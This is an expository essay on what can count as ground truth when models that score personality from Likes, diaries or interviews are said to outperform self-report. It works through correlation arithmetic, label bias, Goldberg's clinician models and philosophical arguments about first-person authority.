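# What counts as ground truth when a model's judgments of people outperform self-report

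## The claim that a model can judge people better than they judge themselves

Personality assessment is the part of psychology that measures lasting differences between people, such as how sociable, orderly or easily upset they are. Psychologists usually measure these traits with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have built computer models that estimate the same traits from material people produce in everyday life, including social media activity, writing, speech and video. They mostly train these models on questionnaire answers or check them against such answers afterwards. Some researchers have reported that a model judges people better than their friends do, and in some respects better than people judge themselves.

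To say that a model judges people better than they judge themselves, we need to know the right answer, or at least which judgment is closer to it. Machine-learning researchers use the term *ground truth* for the values used to decide whether a judgment is right. In personality research, the ground truth is usually a questionnaire. If a model is supposed to be better than the questionnaire, the questionnaire can't be the ground truth, and it is not obvious what can. The same problem arises when AI evaluators (models that score people, texts or other models' outputs) seem to do better than the humans who labelled their training data.

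### The Facebook Likes study

The best-known version of the claim comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model judged their personalities from their Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse a band, brand, film or public figure.

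The questionnaire measured the Big Five, the five broad traits that most studies of personality use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a continuous scale on which everyone has a position, rather than a "type" that some people belong to. Each is also a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers infer from observations and never see directly. For example, they might infer conscientiousness from seeing that a person meets deadlines, keeps a tidy desk, or ticks "agree" beside a statement about being well prepared. A self-report is a person's own answers about themselves, and an informant report is a set of ratings of that person by a friend, relative or colleague. Youyou and colleagues collected both, using questionnaire ratings from participants' Facebook friends as the informant reports.

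The model was simple by present standards. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a study that reused its predictions for 9,327 people, describes it as a LASSO regression with ten-fold cross-validation. A regression of this kind predicts a trait score as a weighted sum:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x records whether the person has Liked a particular page, and each b is that page's weight. An ordinary regression picks the weights that minimize the total squared error, where each error is the gap between the predicted score and the score the person gave themselves. LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative pages to exactly zero. This is useful when there are thousands of pages and most of them have nothing to do with, say, neuroticism. The participants'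 self-ratings are the only measure of their personalities used in the fit.

For the cross-validation, the researchers divide the sample into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, predict the tenth, and rotate until every participant has a prediction from an equation fitted without that participant's answers. This guards well against a model that has merely memorised its data, but not against habits of self-description shared across the sample. Suppose people who Like a certain sort of page tend to overrate their own openness. The fitted weights will reflect that overrating, and they will appear correct when tested on the held-out people, who overrate themselves in the same way.

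Youyou and colleagues measured accuracy as a correlation with self-report. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship between two sets of scores and 0 means no linear relationship. The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with self-reports, and the friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, so the model accounted for only about 31% of the variation in self-reports and the friends for about 24%.

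The study's abstract gives the two figures as plain correlations and mentions no correction for unreliability, and the gap between them is small enough for this to matter. Reliability is how consistent a measure is across repetitions, items or raters, whether or not it measures the right thing. Every questionnaire picks up some random error (a misread item, a bad mood), and random error drags correlations towards zero. The standard formula is

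observed *r* = error-free *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

and a researcher who "corrects for unreliability" divides by the square root to get the error-free figure back. If 0.56 and 0.49 are both uncorrected, then correcting for the unreliability of the self-reports raises both in the same proportion and the model stays ahead. Correcting for the unreliability of the friends' ratings is another matter. With a reliability of 0.75, which would be unremarkable for a short questionnaire, the friends' 0.49 becomes 0.57.

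Whether to make that second correction depends on what someone wants to know. An employer choosing between ratings from a model and ratings from a friend would want the raw figures, because the ratings the employer gets would include the friend's careless errors. A psychologist who wants to know whether Likes reveal more than friends know should correct the figures for both the friends and the model.

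### Three claims in one word

"Outperforms" can mean at least three things here. The agreement claim is that the model agrees with people's self-reports better than their friends do. The prediction claim is that the model's scores predict some outside variable, such as recorded behaviour or a later life outcome, better than self-reports do. Psychologists call this variable a criterion. The closeness claim, which is the one most readers will take away, is that the model's scores are closer than self-reports to what the person is actually like.

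The correlations of 0.56 and 0.49 support the agreement claim. Youyou and colleagues also compared predictions of outcomes including substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and made the prediction claim for only some of them. The word "accurate" in their title suggests the closeness claim, but neither correlation can establish it.

Self-report was the scoring key. Any set of scores correlates perfectly with itself, so self-report automatically gets 1 on this test. A friend, a clinician or a model can equal that only by reproducing the person's answers, including the mistakes. The test can therefore rank friends against models, but it can't rank either above self-report, however accurate their judgments are.

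Scoring judges against self-report can also rank them in the wrong order if the goal is to judge what people are really like. If self-reported conscientiousness correlates 0.80 with actual conscientiousness, a judge who knew the actual values exactly would score 0.80 against self-report. Another judge, who had learned only how people like to describe themselves, might score 0.90 and rank higher.

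The arithmetic of correlations shows how little the agreement figures pin down. Write *m* for the model's correlation with self-report and *s* for self-report's correlation with the truth. The model's own correlation with the truth can then lie anywhere in the range

*m* × *s* ± √((1 − *m*²)(1 − *s*²))

With *m* at 0.56 and *s* at 0.80, the correlation between the model's judgments and the actual trait could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.95. For the friends, at 0.49, the range is −0.13 to 0.92. The extremes are implausible, but the ranges overlap almost completely, and both extend above 0.80. The published figures are therefore compatible with a model that judges people better than they judge themselves, and also with one that judges them much less accurately than their friends do.

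Narrowing the range requires an assumption about errors. The convenient one is that the judges' errors are uncorrelated with people's errors about themselves. Each judge's correlation with the truth is then its correlation with self-report divided by *s*, which gives 0.70 for the model and 0.61 for the friends. The model now beats the friends on correlation with the truth as well as with self-report, but it is still behind self-report at 0.80. It would be ahead only if self-report's correlation with the truth were below about 0.75.

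The assumption is hard to defend for this model because the researchers fitted it to self-reports, so it will have learned whatever part of the errors in those reports the Likes can predict. Friends' judgments may share some of those errors too, since friends have listened to the person's account of themselves for years.

Training a model on questionnaire scores is reasonable, but calling those scores ground truth causes trouble. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, trained models to predict the Big Five from interviews in which 1,408 adults aged 55 to 64 told their life stories. They used participants' scores on a 240-item self-report questionnaire as the "ground-truth personality labels". They also warn in their introduction that self-report instruments depend heavily on people's self-insight and are open to several kinds of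 response bias. The project that supplied the interviews had also collected informant ratings, but the team chose to use self-report alone. That choice is fine for a model meant to predict questionnaire scores, because those scores are then the right answers by definition. It becomes a problem when someone treats the model's remaining error as a measure of how far its predictions are from the person's actual personality.

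### Language models that nobody trained for the task

Youyou and colleagues needed a very large set of self-reports to fit their weights, but general-purpose language models don't need any. Researchers give the model a text and ask for a trait score, a procedure they call zero-shot because the model gets no worked examples. Peters and Matz ran an early test in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), giving Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the scores correlated 0.29 to 0.33 with self-report, well below the 0.56 from the trained Likes model.

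*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, March 2026) is the strongest recent statement of the claim. The team gave seven commercial language models recordings of people saying whatever was passing through their minds and daily video diaries, drawn from two samples totaling more than 160 people. The models' performance varied, and the average of their scores agreed with self-report better than the individual models' scores did. The team describes the agreement as comparable to or above "established benchmarks", which include the agreement between people and those who know them, the results of repeated short surveys in daily life, and earlier models built for the purpose. The abstract reports the result only in relation to these benchmarks and gives no correlation for any of the five traits.

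The comparison with friends and family is weaker than it sounds. *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's news release about the study, says that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. It later acknowledges that the study "did not test how well AI compares with judgments from friends or family". Both statements can be true if the friend and family ratings came from earlier published studies of other people, as the abstract's reference to established benchmarks suggests. But different studies use different questionnaires and samples, so a difference of a few hundredths between them means very little. The 2015 design was better on this point because Youyou and colleagues compared the model with friends of their own participants.

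The release lists other gaps. The team did not test whether the results differ by age, gender or race. No one yet knows whether the models and human judges rely on the same signals, or whether a model could outperform self-report in predicting major outcomes in relationships, education, health or work. So the 2026 study supports a version of the agreement claim, though its figures for human judges come from other studies. The models' scores did predict daily behaviours and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that they carry real information, but not that they predict these outcomes better than self-report does.

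A follow-up by much the same team, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), shows roughly how large the agreement is for mental health problems rather than the Big Five. It reuses the video diaries of 108 people, who spent about a minute each evening for two or three weeks describing the most significant event of their day, in 120 words on average. Six language models read the transcripts and rated each one from 0 to 100 on five domains, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. At the end of each day, participants also filled in an 81-item survey about the past 24 hours.

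When Ringwald and colleagues compared people's average levels over the whole period, the models' scores correlated 0.42 with self-report, with a range of 0.32 to 0.61 across domains. For day-to-day changes within the same person, the correlation was 0.28. They call the 0.42 nearly identical to published figures of 0.43 to 0.45 for agreement between people and informants. That is fair, and it means the models agreed with self-report about as well as friends, relatives and clinicians do, but no better. The researchers leave it to later work to establish whether models can outperform self-report.

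The study's instruction to the models affects how much this kind of agreement shows. It included the words "Respond as if you are the participant", and the researchers in the earlier Big Five study likewise asked the models to answer personality questions the way each person would. A model that follows this instruction is predicting the self-report rather than assessing the person independently. Even if it detected that someone was fooling themselves, following the instruction would mean giving the answer that person would give. So self-report was the target here as well, even though nobody had trained the models on it.

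The diaries are also a kind of self-report, since participants recorded how they had behaved and felt. Someone who thinks of themselves as patient will probably describe the day's quarrel that way, then answer the questionnaire to match. Some of the 0.42 may come from people's view of themselves shaping both sets of answers, though it is unclear how much. Likes are less exposed to this problem because clicking on a band's page is not a description of oneself, although it can still involve some self-presentation.

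Self-report is not a single standard either. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' scores with a questionnaire that the same people had completed at the start of the study, average agreement fell from 0.42 to 0.28. In one domain, anankastia, the models' departures from self-report also seem to be more than error. The team uses this term for pathological constraint, which includes rigidity, risk aversion and emotional restraint. Participants' daily reports of anankastia were unrelated to anything trained interviewers had recorded about them, but the models' ratings correlated at 0.30 with the interviewers' count of anxiety, depression and related symptoms. This evidence is weak, because neither the models' ratings nor the participants' reports agreed with the interviewers' ratings of anankastia itself. Still, scoring the models against self-report would count every one of those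 departures as an error.

Agreement also varies a great deal with the material and the model. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, scores from a conversation with a language model correlated 0.38 to 0.58 with questionnaire scores, depending on the trait. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, the correlations for two models reading Facebook posts were only 0.18 to 0.31, even after the researchers corrected for error in the self-reports. Averaging the models helped slightly. Agreement was lower still in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, where GPT-5 mini's scores from interviews with 518 people were nearly useless for predicting their questionnaire answers. The best correlation was 0.158, for conscientiousness, and the one for extraversion was slightly negative. Asking the model to reason step by step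 before answering made almost no difference.

It is unclear why models do so much worse with interviews than with one-minute diaries. The choice of models may partly explain the gap, since GPT-5 mini, a small model, judged the interviews alone, while the diary studies averaged the judgments of six or seven mostly larger models. The interviewers' questions may also have drawn out less of what the questionnaire covers. Until someone runs the same models on both kinds of text, a claim that "language models" match or beat human judges should name the models and the kind of text.

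### What could serve as the ground truth

Every correlation with self-report in these studies measures only how well a model recovers what people say about themselves. Any broader claim requires choosing a different standard or defending self-report as the right one. There are four serious candidates.

One view treats the person's own report as the standard, because nobody else has access to their thoughts and feelings or has been present for their whole life. A second relies on people who know the person well, on the grounds that personality is largely how someone behaves towards others, and others are better placed to see it. A third, common among measurement specialists, holds that the standard is an underlying trait which self-reports, informant reports and models all measure imperfectly, so no single source can serve as ground truth. The last requires no overall description of the person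 and counts a judgment as better if it better predicts the criterion, or better serves the decision, for which it was wanted.

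## How a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from

A model fitted to people's questionnaire answers can be more accurate than those answers because it learns patterns that hold across thousands of people. It learns errors that many people share, but not careless mistakes, which don't form a pattern. Whether the model is more accurate than its labels depends mostly on how much of each kind of error they contain.

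### What a model learns from self-reports

Suppose a person's questionnaire score is the sum of three parts:

S = T + B + E

S is the self-report. T is the true score, or where the person really stands on the trait. B is shared bias, such as a settled habit of describing oneself generously, which would recur if the person filled in the questionnaire again. E is random error, which would be different next time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that T, B and E are independent, so knowing one doesn't help to guess the others. Their variances then add up to the variance of S.

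The equation assumes that a true score exists. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption openly and calls it trait realism, the view that each person has a real standing on the Big Five that nobody can observe directly. Someone who regards self-report as the standard could reply that there is no true score apart from S, so S cannot be wrong. Someone who cares only about predicting outcomes doesn't need T. The assumption that B is independent of T is also doubtful. If disorganized people are the most likely to overrate how organized they are, B depends on T and the calculation becomes more complicated.

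Now take all the people who have Liked much the same Facebook pages. A regression gives them much the same predicted score, which will be close to the group's average self-report:

predicted score ≈ average T + average B + average E

Random errors raise some people's scores and lower others', so in a large group the average E is close to zero. The other two averages needn't be, and the model can't separate them, because both raise or lower the scores in the labels.

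The model also misses some real differences between people. Two people with identical Likes get identical scores, even if one of them is far more conscientious than the other. So the model removes E, but it also loses whatever part of T its inputs don't reveal. Leaving bias aside, it is more accurate than the self-report when the error from E is larger than the error from losing that part of T. The same trade-off applies when AI developers train a capable model on labels from a weaker one.

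### Equal agreement, unequal accuracy

If S has a variance of 1, with 0.6 from T, 0.2 from B and 0.2 from E, then self-report's correlation with the truth is √0.6, or about 0.77.

Imagine two models built from different material. Model 1 captures 80% of the variance in T and none of the variance in B. Model 2 captures only 47% of the variance in T, but all of the variance in B. Write *a* for the share of T's variance that a model captures and *b* for the share of B's. If the inputs that reveal T are unrelated to those that reveal B, then

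correlation with self-report = √(0.6*a* + 0.2*b*)

correlation with the truth = *a*√0.6 ÷ √(0.6*a* + 0.2*b*)

For Model 1, the sum under the root is 0.48 + 0. For Model 2, it is 0.28 + 0.20, which is also 0.48. Both models therefore have a correlation of 0.69 with self-report, but their correlations with the truth are 0.89 for Model 1 and 0.52 for Model 2.

| | Share of T captured | Share of B captured | Correlation with self-report | Correlation with the truth |
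|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Model 1 | 80% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Model 2 | 47% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Model 1 after it also learns B | 80% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Model 1 is much more accurate than self-report and Model 2 is much less accurate, but testing them against self-reports can't show this. Even a new sample wouldn't help if the people in it had the same biases.

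The bottom row is more worrying for developers. Suppose Model 1's team gives it new material and it learns all of B. Its correlation with the truth drops from 0.89 to 0.75, slightly below that of the self-reports. But the change would look like a clear success, because the model's agreement with self-report rises from 0.69 to 0.82.

Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the effect of E but not of B. B recurs every time someone takes the questionnaire, so it counts towards reliability, which here is 0.8 (0.6 from T plus 0.2 from B). Dividing each model's 0.69 by √0.8 gives 0.77 for both, which is the correlation with T + B, or what people would say about themselves on average if they answered many times. As an estimate of accuracy, 0.77 is too low for Model 1 and far too high for Model 2.

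### How good the agreement has to be

The calculation is simpler if the model has learned no bias, either because the labels contain none or because the inputs don't reveal it. The model's scores can then be related to S only through T, so

correlation of model with S = (correlation of model with T) × (correlation of S with T)

As before, dividing the model's correlation with S by the correlation of S with T gives its accuracy. The model beats self-report if the result is larger than the correlation of S with T, which means that

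correlation of model with S > (correlation of S with T)²

When random error is the only fault in the labels, the right-hand side is the questionnaire's reliability, which is also the correlation we would expect between two separate administrations of it. So the model has to correlate with the questionnaire more strongly than a second administration would, which is hard when the questionnaire is long and carefully made.

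The Facebook Likes model, which correlated 0.56 with self-reports, is much less accurate than the self-reports if random error is their only fault. The 50- and 60-item questionnaires that Hickman and colleagues used had average reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.89, judged by how consistently people answered items on the same trait, and the Facebook study's questionnaire was longer, at 100 items. With a cautious reliability of 0.80, the self-reports would correlate 0.89 with the truth and the model's judgments 0.63.

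For the model to be more accurate than the self-reports, T would have to account for less than 56% of the variance in the self-reports. With a reliability of 0.80, that leaves at least 24% for B, the lasting bias. The model would also have to have learned none of that bias, even though its developers fitted it to labels that contain it. This isn't impossible, since Likes might reveal little about how people flatter themselves. But anyone who says that the Likes model is more accurate than self-report has to assume something like this, and the correlation of 0.56 is not evidence for it. If that figure already includes a correction for unreliability, the raw correlation is lower and the case for the model is weaker.

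### Goldberg's models of clinicians

A model can improve more on its labels when they are noisier, and one person's quick judgments are usually much noisier than a long questionnaire. The classic demonstration is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed a study of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. In that study, 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire for assessing mental disorders. Goldberg could check these ratings against the patients' diagnoses.

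For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted the clinician's own ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the formula and the clinician matched the diagnoses. The typical clinician's correlation was 0.28 and the typical formula's was 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the formulas more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

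He also worked out when this should happen. A clinician's accuracy can be written as

G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the formulas don't explain, so it is high if the clinician notices something real that a weighted sum misses. The formula that predicts the clinician's ratings has an accuracy of G × Rₑ. Replacing the clinician with that formula therefore adds G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) to accuracy and removes the term that contains C.

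For the typical clinician, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ about 0.77, G 0.68 and C only 0.08. The gain is about 0.072 and the loss about 0.046, a net improvement of roughly 0.03. Clinicians in this field believed that telling psychotic from neurotic profiles required a feel for complicated combinations of scores. They may have had a little of that skill, but it added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

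Goldberg's group result supports this explanation. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a formula fitted to those averages correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so there was almost nothing left for the formula to improve. The plain average was also more accurate than the formula fitted to a typical clinician's ratings, which suggests adding raters, if the budget allows, before turning to a model.

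The formulas removed E but kept any systematic mistakes the clinicians made (B). Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about which information matters, a model of their judgments will reproduce it.

Some of the diagnoses may also have depended on the test scores. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which in this kind of research normally means that whoever made the diagnosis didn't rely on the test being evaluated. In two of these samples, the typical formula beat the clinician, by 0.02 and 0.10. In the third and largest, with 181 patients, it lost by 0.07. Much of the formula's overall advantage therefore comes from the four samples not marked as uncontaminated.

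In an older experiment that Goldberg describes, Yntema and Torgerson avoided this difficulty by setting the right answers themselves. They taught people a complicated rule for judging objects by size, shape and colour. One participant's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct values, and a linear model of those judgments had a correlation of 0.89, even though the rule wasn't linear.

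A model that beats the judge it imitates may do so less because of the judge's insight than because it combines sensible information the same way every time. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a later paper by Robyn Dawes, gives an example from graduate admissions. An admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48, even though it had not been fitted to the committee's decisions.

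### Training on raters' judgments instead of self-reports

Hickman and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by training the same kind of model twice on the same mock job interviews, changing only the source of the labels. Students and online workers recorded video answers to set questions, and many also filled in a self-report Big Five questionnaire. At least three trained raters watched each person's videos and rated the same five traits on a ten-item form. The researchers call these ratings interviewer reports, but the raters worked only from the recordings and, unlike the friends in the Facebook study, did not know the people they rated.

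The team had ratings for 1,073 people and usable self-reports for 841. Software extracted the words people used, vocal qualities such as pitch and loudness, and facial movements. The team then fitted a LASSO-like regression for each trait and label source in each of three samples.

Models trained on raters' judgments had an average correlation of 0.40 with those judgments in held-out people. For models trained on self-reports, the average was 0.12. When the researchers applied the models to the other samples, where people had answered different questions, the averages were 0.37 and 0.07.

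The 0.40 summarizes results that vary widely by trait, from 0.27 for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) to 0.65 for extraversion. The researchers compared these with the agreement between two individual raters, which averaged 0.46 in the sample where it was highest. That benchmark is a little too easy because the models were predicting averages over several raters, which contain less random error than one rater's judgment. One rater's expected correlation with such an average is about 0.58. The extraversion models beat that, but the conscientiousness models, at 0.42, don't.

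Random error can't explain why raters' judgments were so much easier to predict than self-reports, because the judgments were less reliable. Their average reliability was 0.60 to 0.72 across the three samples, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for self-reports, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures measure somewhat different kinds of consistency. Correcting for unreliability widens the gap in predictability, to about 0.49 for raters' judgments and 0.13 for self-reports. Raters' judgments must therefore contain more that a model can learn from a video, but this could be T, B or both.

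A fourth sample of 99 students did the interview twice, usually a week or two apart, and their scores show how a model can be consistent without measuring much. Models trained on self-reports gave people fairly similar scores both times, with an average correlation of 0.46, close to the 0.50 for models trained on raters. The researchers then compared one model's scores from the first interview with a different model's scores from the second. For extraversion, the scores still correlated at 0.66 when the models were trained on raters, but at only 0.02 when they were trained on self-reports, apparently because each self-report model relied on different cues. Emotional stability was the exception, with a correlation of 0.29 for the self-report models and only 0.05 for the rater models.

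More data might have helped the self-report models, which were trained on between 170 and 382 people. In *Machine Learning Research Requires Smaller Sample Sizes than Previously Thought*, Hickman, Liff and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training data for automatically scored interviews. For most attributes, they found little improvement beyond about 500 people, which is more than any of the self-report models had.

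Sample size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond traditional interviews*, asked 710 participants questions chosen to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. Their models explained 32% of the variance in observers' ratings of those traits (a correlation of about 0.57) but only 12% in self-reports (about 0.35). Both correlations are higher than the averages in the earlier study, but the gap remains.

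Auer (2022), in *Choosing a “Source of Truth”*, also found that models using interview transcripts predicted interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness much better than they predicted self-reports of it. The models' scores had statistical properties similar to those of the labels they were trained on, whether those were interviewers' ratings or self-reports. Auer calls this a proxy effect. The resemblance was incomplete, so she warns against assuming that evidence about the labels also applies to the model.

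When a model drops the error in its labels, its scores can show larger group differences, relative to their spread, than the labels do. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that their models often amplified gender differences, in favour of women. A model's predictions vary less than the labels it learned from. If it explains 32% of the variance, the standard deviation of its predictions is only about 57% of the labels'. Suppose women's ratings average 0.20 standard deviations higher than men's and the model reproduces that gap in full. The gap is then 0.35 standard deviations of the model's scores, because those scores are less spread out. This may not be what happened in their study, but it shows how a modest bias in the labels can matter more in the model's scores, even if the model adds no bias.

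### Model and rater watched the same video

Hickman and colleagues suggest that developers who want to avoid the problems of self-report in hiring should probably train on interviewers' ratings. SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, repeats this advice in its summary of the study, but cautions that the participants were mostly students in mock interviews and that nobody had checked the scores against job performance. The advice is reasonable if the aim is a model whose scores carry over to new interviews, but raters' judgments could be easier to predict without being more accurate.

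The raters and the model both had only the video to go on. Apart from random error, each rating is a reaction to something in the recording, so a good enough model could in principle reproduce the ratings even if they had nothing to do with personality. For example, if raters gave high marks for conscientiousness to anyone with a deep voice, the model would learn to do the same and would agree closely with them.

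People rate themselves based on years of experience that no camera recorded. Someone may know that they have never missed a deadline but not mention it in a seven-minute interview. Without such information, the model would agree poorly with self-reports even if the self-reports were perfectly accurate.

The cross-sample results rule out some explanations, since a model that had learned only the peculiarities of one set of questions would have failed on the next, but they don't rule out shared bias. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency might come from stereotypes about appearance and common habits of interpreting behaviour, which raters would bring to every sample. They add that some apparent rater errors may be accurate. For example, raters tend to assume that good qualities go together, which may be partly true.

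Conscientiousness is a good place to look for bias, because raters' judgments of it barely correlated with self-reports (0.09 on average). In all three samples, the models trained on raters' judgments gave higher scores to people who talked more and used longer words, and lower scores to people who often used words like "OK" and "yes". These differences seem to reflect how articulate people are at least as much as how conscientious they are.

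The two student samples offer some support for this reading. Raters' judgments of conscientiousness correlated at 0.17 and 0.19 with scores on the verbal section of the SAT, a college admissions test, while self-reported conscientiousness was almost unrelated to them (−0.01 and 0.06). Self-reports correlated more strongly with high-school grades, which presumably depend more on steady work, at 0.22 and 0.25 against 0.09 and 0.10 for raters. Neither source was clearly better at predicting college grades. Raters seem to have given some credit for verbal ability, but the correlations are small and the students reported their own scores and grades.

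The same data show slight evidence of Goldberg's effect. When the researchers trained a model on raters' judgments in one student sample and applied it to the other, its conscientiousness scores correlated 0.21 with high-school grades, compared with 0.09 for the judgments of the second sample's own raters. When they swapped the samples, however, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.11 for the model and 0.10 for the raters. The model did not do better than self-report in either sample.

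A language model that wasn't trained on a study's labels can't have learned their peculiarities. In *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the personalities of 685 people from mock interviews about as well as a model built for the task, or better. This makes it less likely that models match human ratings only by fitting one set of raters. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of the same stereotypes, so they may still share the raters' biases.

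A better test would compare the model's judgments with evidence that doesn't come from the video. For a model trained on strangers' ratings of a recorded interview, this could be ratings from colleagues who have worked with the person for years, or records of what the person did. If the model had learned mainly how people come across on camera, it should agree much less with these sources than with the strangers.

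## The view that a person's own report is the standard

The calculations above assumed that people can be wrong about themselves and that other evidence could show it. Many people doubt this. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 61 people how accurately people judge their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. The respondents thought people were better judges of themselves for all 25 behaviours except laughing. Vazire and Mehl also quote an anonymous journal reviewer who wrote that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings". If the reviewer was right, a model could at best reproduce people's self-ratings.

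*Personality Data*, a chapter from psychologist David Funder's textbook (W. W. Norton), sets out the case for self-report well, although Funder thinks no source of data is perfect. You are present in every situation of your life, while even your closest friends see you in only a few. You also know your own thoughts, feelings and intentions, and the meaning of an action often depends on the intention behind it. Some attributes, such as self-esteem, consist partly of how you see yourself. Your view of yourself also affects how you act, because you attempt what you think you can do and try to get others to see you as you see yourself.

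These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Being present in every situation gives a person more observations, but a recorder could collect many of the same ones. The influence of self-views shows that they matter, but not that they are correct. Someone who wrongly thinks they are bad with people may avoid parties for years because of it. No outside observer can match a person's access to their own thoughts and feelings, so the case for self-report is strongest for attributes that consist mainly of those.

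### First-person authority

Funder's case is that people usually have more evidence about themselves than anyone else does. Philosophers discuss a related idea, first-person authority. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes it roughly as being owed a special sort of deference when you say what mental state you are in. One explanation for this deference is *privileged access*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised 2026) describes as knowledge of your own mind that is especially secure, or that you get by a method only you can use. Another is that deference is a rule of ordinary conversation, so if you say you believe it's raining, someone who replies "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people use such statements.

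Neither explanation supports the reviewer's claim about personality. Few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their mental states. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she doesn't. More importantly, these theories are mostly about what someone is thinking or feeling now. Conscientiousness is a pattern that lasts for years, and you learn how often you have been late from memory and from observing your own behaviour, not from introspection. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that self-knowledge in general differs from knowledge of others mainly because we are always there to watch ourselves, so on his view an observer with better records could know us better than we do.

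Some also argue on moral grounds that people's accounts of themselves deserve deference. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, an essay on emotion-recognition software, objects to ranking a system's label for someone's inner life above the person's own. In its example, the software labels a user anxious and the user says they were only tired. The user may deserve the last word on what goes into their record even if the software is right, so a duty to accept their account is not evidence that it is accurate.

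Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, distinguishes three kinds of authority that people can have over claims about themselves. Authority is ethical if others ought to accept a person's claim, epistemic if the claim is the best available evidence, and metaphysical if making the claim helps to make it true. Woollard argues that people have all three kinds of authority over their gender, though none is absolute. The argument doesn't automatically carry over to personality, since saying that you are punctual doesn't make you punctual. The epistemic and metaphysical kinds matter for choosing a ground truth, and how much of either a person has depends on the attribute.

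### Pain, self-esteem, anxiety, talkativeness and considerateness

The case for self-report is strongest for present pain. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are poor judges of their own current experience, but grants that it is hard to be badly mistaken about a vivid pain. He sees more room for error when a pain is mild and might be confused with an itch, or when a football player sincerely denies being hurt.

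It is hard to say what would prove that someone is mistaken about what they feel. Researchers can recognise pain on a brain scan only because they have matched earlier scans with what people said they felt. A scan checked against thousands of reports might reveal one person's mistake, much as a model can remove random error from its labels, but it couldn't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. For most purposes, the person's own report therefore has to be the standard.

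People can misreport their self-esteem, through carelessness or a wish to impress, but it's hard to see how they could be wrong about their own opinion of themselves. Some psychologists think there is also an implicit kind of self-esteem, which people can't report. They measure it indirectly, for example by how much people prefer the letters in their own names, or how quickly they respond when words about themselves are paired with pleasant words. *Self-Knowledge: Its Limits, Value, and Potential for Improvement* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) reports that the correlations between these measures and stated self-esteem range from zero to weakly positive.

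This doesn't show that people are wrong about their self-esteem, because the indirect tests may be poor measures of it or may measure something else. If a model inferred low self-esteem from a video of someone who sincerely reported high self-esteem, its developers would have to show that they and that person meant the same thing by "self-esteem" before calling the report mistaken.

Anxiety is both a feeling and a lasting tendency. People have evidence about their present feelings that nobody else has, but Schwitzgebel doubts that they always read it correctly. In his example, his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but concludes that she is right, as she usually is. One could reply that he was angry without feeling it, and so made no mistake about his feelings.

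A personality questionnaire is supposed to show how anxious someone generally is compared with other people. Knowing your own feelings isn't enough to make that comparison, because you have no access to anyone else's. You could describe all your worries correctly and still be wrong that you worry more than most people.

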